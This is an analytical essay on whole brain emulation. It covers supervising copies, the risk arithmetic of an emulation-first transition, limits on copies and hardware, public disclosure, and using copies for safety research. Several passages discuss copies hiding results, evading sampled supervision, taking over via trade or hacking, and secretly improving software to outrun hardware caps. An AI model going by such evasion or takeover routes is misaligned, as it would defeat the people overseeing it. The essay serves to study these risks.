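No member of a clan would be smarter than its original. If one copied chemist began hiding results, the chemist's living colleagues could probably catch the copy, just as they might catch the original. This protection weakens as the number of copies grows.

Suppose the 10,000 researchers whom the copies replaced now supervise the copies. Each supervisor would watch one copy if there were 10,000, but a hundred if there were a million. With a hundred, a supervisor working a 40-hour week would have 24 minutes to check each copy's 40 hours of work. The supervisors are also average researchers checking the work of someone much better. They could inspect a random sample, which would reveal widespread cheating but probably miss a plot among a few copies. Other copies could do the checking if people trusted them.

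Some work would still be beyond the clan. Bostrom notes that a single genius, Proust, wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and doubts that an office full of hack writers could match it. Copies of Proust would write far better novels than the hacks, but they might still fail at anything Proust couldn't do alone. The problems Bostrom has in mind have many parts that depend on one another, so nobody can check one part separately. Solving them might take ideas too complicated for a human brain.

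It is hard to say which strategic problems are like this. Perfectly predicting a rival's politics might be one. Designing a superhuman mind might be another, in which case the limit would protect people from the clan's most dangerous project. But being unable to think like a better mind doesn't prevent copies from building one. Human researchers have already built machines that beat every human at chess, and AI now proves theorems that mathematicians could not. The researchers built the chess machines without understanding their moves in advance, because they could measure whether each version played better than the last, and copies could use the same method.

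This is why Bostrom worries about a second transition. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks emulation would probably reduce the risk when AI arrived later, because emulations would already be numerous and fast, and the gap between the controllers and the new AI would be smaller. But the world would have to survive the arrival of emulation as well. If the first transition has a probability p₁ of ending in catastrophe, and the second has a probability p₂ once the world has survived the first, then

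total risk = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20% risk. If the arrival of emulation carries a 5% risk, developing emulation first is safer only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below 16%. If emulation carries a 10% risk, the later risk must fall to 11%, so emulation has to prevent almost half of the danger from AI. Mass copying could raise the risk from emulation by helping a dictator, and lower the later risk from AI by providing more safety researchers. Bostrom found the overall balance unclear.

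He also questioned whether slowing the transition would be entirely good. A slower transition would leave more time for control, but it would also make several competing powers more likely to emerge, which he thought might be bad. Another danger was that research intended for emulation would instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without necessarily having human motives.

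### Emulation as a workshop for safe AI

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that emulation is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design general AI, emulated ones can do it faster, so a world of emulations either builds such AI or somehow stops research. Competition could also gradually remove human values, and a single clan could take over through trade or hacking.

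Salamon thought the present world is also unstable and could end up in totalitarianism, extinction, or an intelligence explosion, controlled or not. She argued that emulation should therefore be judged by whether it makes a controlled outcome more likely. She thought it probably would, mainly because people know more about human minds than about AI and could prepare safety measures in advance.

Her most striking example was a race in which one side is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader's emulations think a thousand times faster than people, that lead gives them four thousand years to work on safety. Copies at human speed would gain much less. If a million of them speed up safety research 6 to 9 times, a four-year lead provides about 23 to 36 years of progress. With 10,000 copies, it provides 7 to 11 years. The clan might make 50 to 340 years of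 progress if the work were entirely theoretical, but any experiments would still have only four years to run.

Another benefit she described disappears without speed. She mentioned Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. If emulations sped up along with their computers, the AI programs they studied would not seem to get faster, so they would be easier to keep track of. A large clan running at human speed would still have to keep up with ever faster programs.

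Salamon was least sure that anyone could make emulation arrive first. Better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would help, but they would also speed up AI that resembles the brain. *Foresight Institute's 2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop (2023)*, which brought together thirty researchers, also warned that understanding human thought might speed up AI. It expressed hope that emulations would be easier than AI to align with people and could help to make AI safe, but said the plan could work only if general AI was not very close and a concerted effort could bring emulation forward significantly.

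Neither condition looks likely in late 2026. AI already does a growing share of research, while Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. Very capable AI could shorten the wait by analysing brain images and improving the models, but some steps would still take months. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin. Researchers would also want to test the whole method on mice, then prepare and image a human brain. These steps could easily take a year or more after such AI appeared. By then, the transition that emulation was supposed to make safer might be over.

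Cost also favors AI over emulation. If one instance of a leading language model takes 8 to 16 chips, the hardware for one simple emulation could instead run about 800 to 4,700 instances. AI could keep getting cheaper while engineers worked on emulation, leaving emulated researchers only the work that specifically needed a human mind, such as judging what a particular person would approve of.

An international halt to AI development is the main situation in which emulation could still matter. Governments might forbid stronger AI but allow brain scanning, and use copied researchers to work out how to resume safely. The halt would have to last until the copies were ready, and governments would have to prefer them to living researchers, who are already available and much cheaper. The case is narrow, but a safety advantage for emulations would be worth the most there.

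### Familiar people in unfamiliar numbers

In the mailing-list post *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, Sandberg (2011) explained why he thought the world would be more likely to survive emulation than AI. AI designers would have to find a motive that stayed safe even in situations they had never imagined, then build it without mistakes under pressure from competitors. An emulation would start with human motives, which are "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor". He made the same point more briefly in *Why early singularities are softer*, saying he thought emulation had an advantage in docility.

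Sandberg expected emulations to be hard to improve. A brain is messy and expensive to run, so an owner who wanted more brainpower would have to run more copies or faster ones, and a single agent would be unlikely to gain control of most resources. Societies already use police, markets and other institutions to get unreliable people to work together. Sandberg thought these could restrain emulations but not a lone superintelligence.

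Sandberg was replying to Richard Loosemore, who had reached the opposite conclusion. Loosemore thought that designers could control an AI's motives but would have no control over those of an unmodified human upload. In 2011 neither had much evidence about advanced AI. Today's leading systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they are less alien than the designed minds Sandberg worried about, and researchers can examine their internal workings. But knowing what a system has read doesn't establish what it will do. Sandberg's argument still has force, although the advantage he saw in emulation is probably smaller now.

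Copying weakens the argument, at a point Sandberg himself noticed. He added a caveat about huge numbers of copies of one person and about superorganisms made of copies, though he still classed the superorganisms as a soft takeoff derived from humans. Police restrain criminals partly because most people are not accomplices, and markets restrain a greedy company because rivals want its customers. A town of copies of one person, all with the same grievance, might have neither restraint. People know almost nothing about how a million identical scientists would behave, even though they know a lot about individual ones.

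Bostrom had more basic doubts, according to *Superintelligence 27*. Humans are often not very nice, and preserving someone's values might take a more faithful emulation than preserving their ability to work. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that an emulation might do some human tasks while being alien in other ways. Drugs and lack of sleep show that small chemical changes can easily affect mood and judgement. If the rules for how an emulation's synapses change were slightly wrong, a copied chemist might pass every chemistry test yet gradually become a different person.

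Copying a flawed model could make such a fault much more dangerous. Suppose an emulation has a 1% chance of becoming violent after five years. Among a million emulations of different people, about 10,000 would become violent at different times, and the rest could help to stop them. If all million are instead copies of one saved state, and the risk comes from a fault in that state, there is a 99% chance that none becomes violent and a 1% chance that nearly all do. The average number of violent emulations is about the same in both cases, but nearly a million violent copies could overwhelm everyone else.

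An operator could reduce this danger by starting a hundred copies two years before the others and watching them closely. At human speed, a fault that takes five years to appear would show up in the first hundred when the million had been running for only three years. The test would be imperfect, because the copies would have different experiences, and a million of them would have opportunities that a hundred did not. It would also leave most of the hardware without copies for two years, which an owner in a race would be reluctant to accept.

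### Limits on copies and hardware

A government could try to preserve time to react by limiting how many copies work in a field. In the combined estimate, keeping progress to twice its old pace would require a limit of about 5,600 copies if λ is 0.7, or 13,000 if λ is 0.4. A limit that allowed a fivefold speed-up would be about 40,000 or 430,000, respectively. Because the right number depends so much on λ, a regulator would have to start with a low limit and raise it after measuring its effects. Raising a limit is also much easier than persuading an owner to shut down existing copies.

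A limit on copies alone would be easy to evade. An owner restricted to 5,600 copies could run them ten times faster, which needs about ten times the hardware but no extra copies. The faster copies would also avoid much of the duplication that holds back a large group. A limit on total computing would cover both speed and numbers and be easier to check, since chips are physical objects, while saved states are files that anyone can hide.

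Hardware limits work best when each emulation needs many chips. At first, 5,600 copies would need more chips than the world has. Once a copy needs only 11 chips and costs as much to run as a researcher's wage, 5,600 copies would need about 62,000 chips, less than a third of the number at an average site among the sixty largest. If the chips needed per copy fell another tenfold, they would need about 6,200. The government would have to keep lowering the limit as software improved, and the copies might be making those improvements in secret.

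The same chips would run AI for hospitals, banks and armies, so a strict limit would have powerful opponents. *Why early singularities are softer* considered slowing hardware progress to avoid a large stock of spare computing power, but doubted that anyone would want to. Eckersley and Sandberg raised the danger that computing time might be easy to steal. If so, a legal limit would mostly restrain people who obey the law.

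### Making the numbers public

Governments could require every operator to publish how many copies it runs, how fast they think, and which originals they came from. This would help others prepare, though it would not slow anyone down. A rival that learned of 10,000 copied codebreakers could replace its ciphers before the copies broke them. Voters could also object while a clan of copies was still small enough to stop.

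Checking the figures would be the hard part. A clan of 10,000 at 11 chips per copy would use 110,000 chips, and the chips alone would draw about 77 megawatts if they were H100s. No operator could hide that much electricity use from its supplier. But a data centre running language models on as many chips would draw just as much, so an inspector would have to know what the chips were computing. Owners would resist this because the same inspection might expose their software or the copies' private thoughts.

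Even an honest count of copies doesn't show what they are working on, which matters most. Ten thousand copies designing batteries are less worrying than a hundred designing a plague, and an owner can move copies from one project to the other within a day. Publishing the count might also start a race, since a government that learned its rival had 100,000 copies might decide it needed 200,000.

Publishing the number of copies can conflict with keeping dangerous methods secret. At the Foresight Institute workshop, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart stressed the need to keep technical insights about emulation confidential, and warned that spreading knowledge of advanced technology could do harm. Operators could report how many copies they had without explaining how to make one. Outsiders would then have to trust a small group of inspectors who understood the secret methods, and a government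 might try to recruit those inspectors as spies.

### Copies that work on safety

An owner could also assign copies to making later minds safe. The benefit depends on how much more the copies speed up safety research than the research that creates the danger. If both go six times as fast, researchers will have solved no more safety problems by the time the dangerous AI arrives than they would have without the copies, and governments will have had a sixth of the time to respond.

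Suppose 1,000 average researchers work on safety and 9,000 work on making AI more capable. If 100,000 copies with a q of 5.7 join the safety researchers, and a tenth of the time is fixed, safety research goes 6 to 9 times as fast while capability research continues at its old pace. If a rival then adds 100,000 similar copies to capability research, that research speeds up 4 to 7 times, which cancels most of the gain. Safety research still comes out somewhat ahead because the same number of copies makes a bigger difference to a smaller field.

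That result reverses if safety research involves more waiting. A fault in a new mind might take years to appear, however many researchers are watching for it. If 30% of the time in safety research can't be shortened, copying speeds it up only about threefold, and capability research advances faster. Copies therefore help most with safety problems that researchers can settle by proof or short experiments, and least with finding out whether a mind stays trustworthy over many years.

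The copies would also have to be honest about what they found. An owner who wants to release a profitable AI could choose originals who tend to be optimistic about its risks, or restart any copy that raises an objection. If copies of the same person design the AI and check it, the checkers will share the designers' blind spots. Copies of several originals, employed by someone who gains nothing from the release, would be more likely to find a serious fault. They would still need the authority to delay the AI, because a rival's copies could otherwise finish a similar system before the investigation ended.
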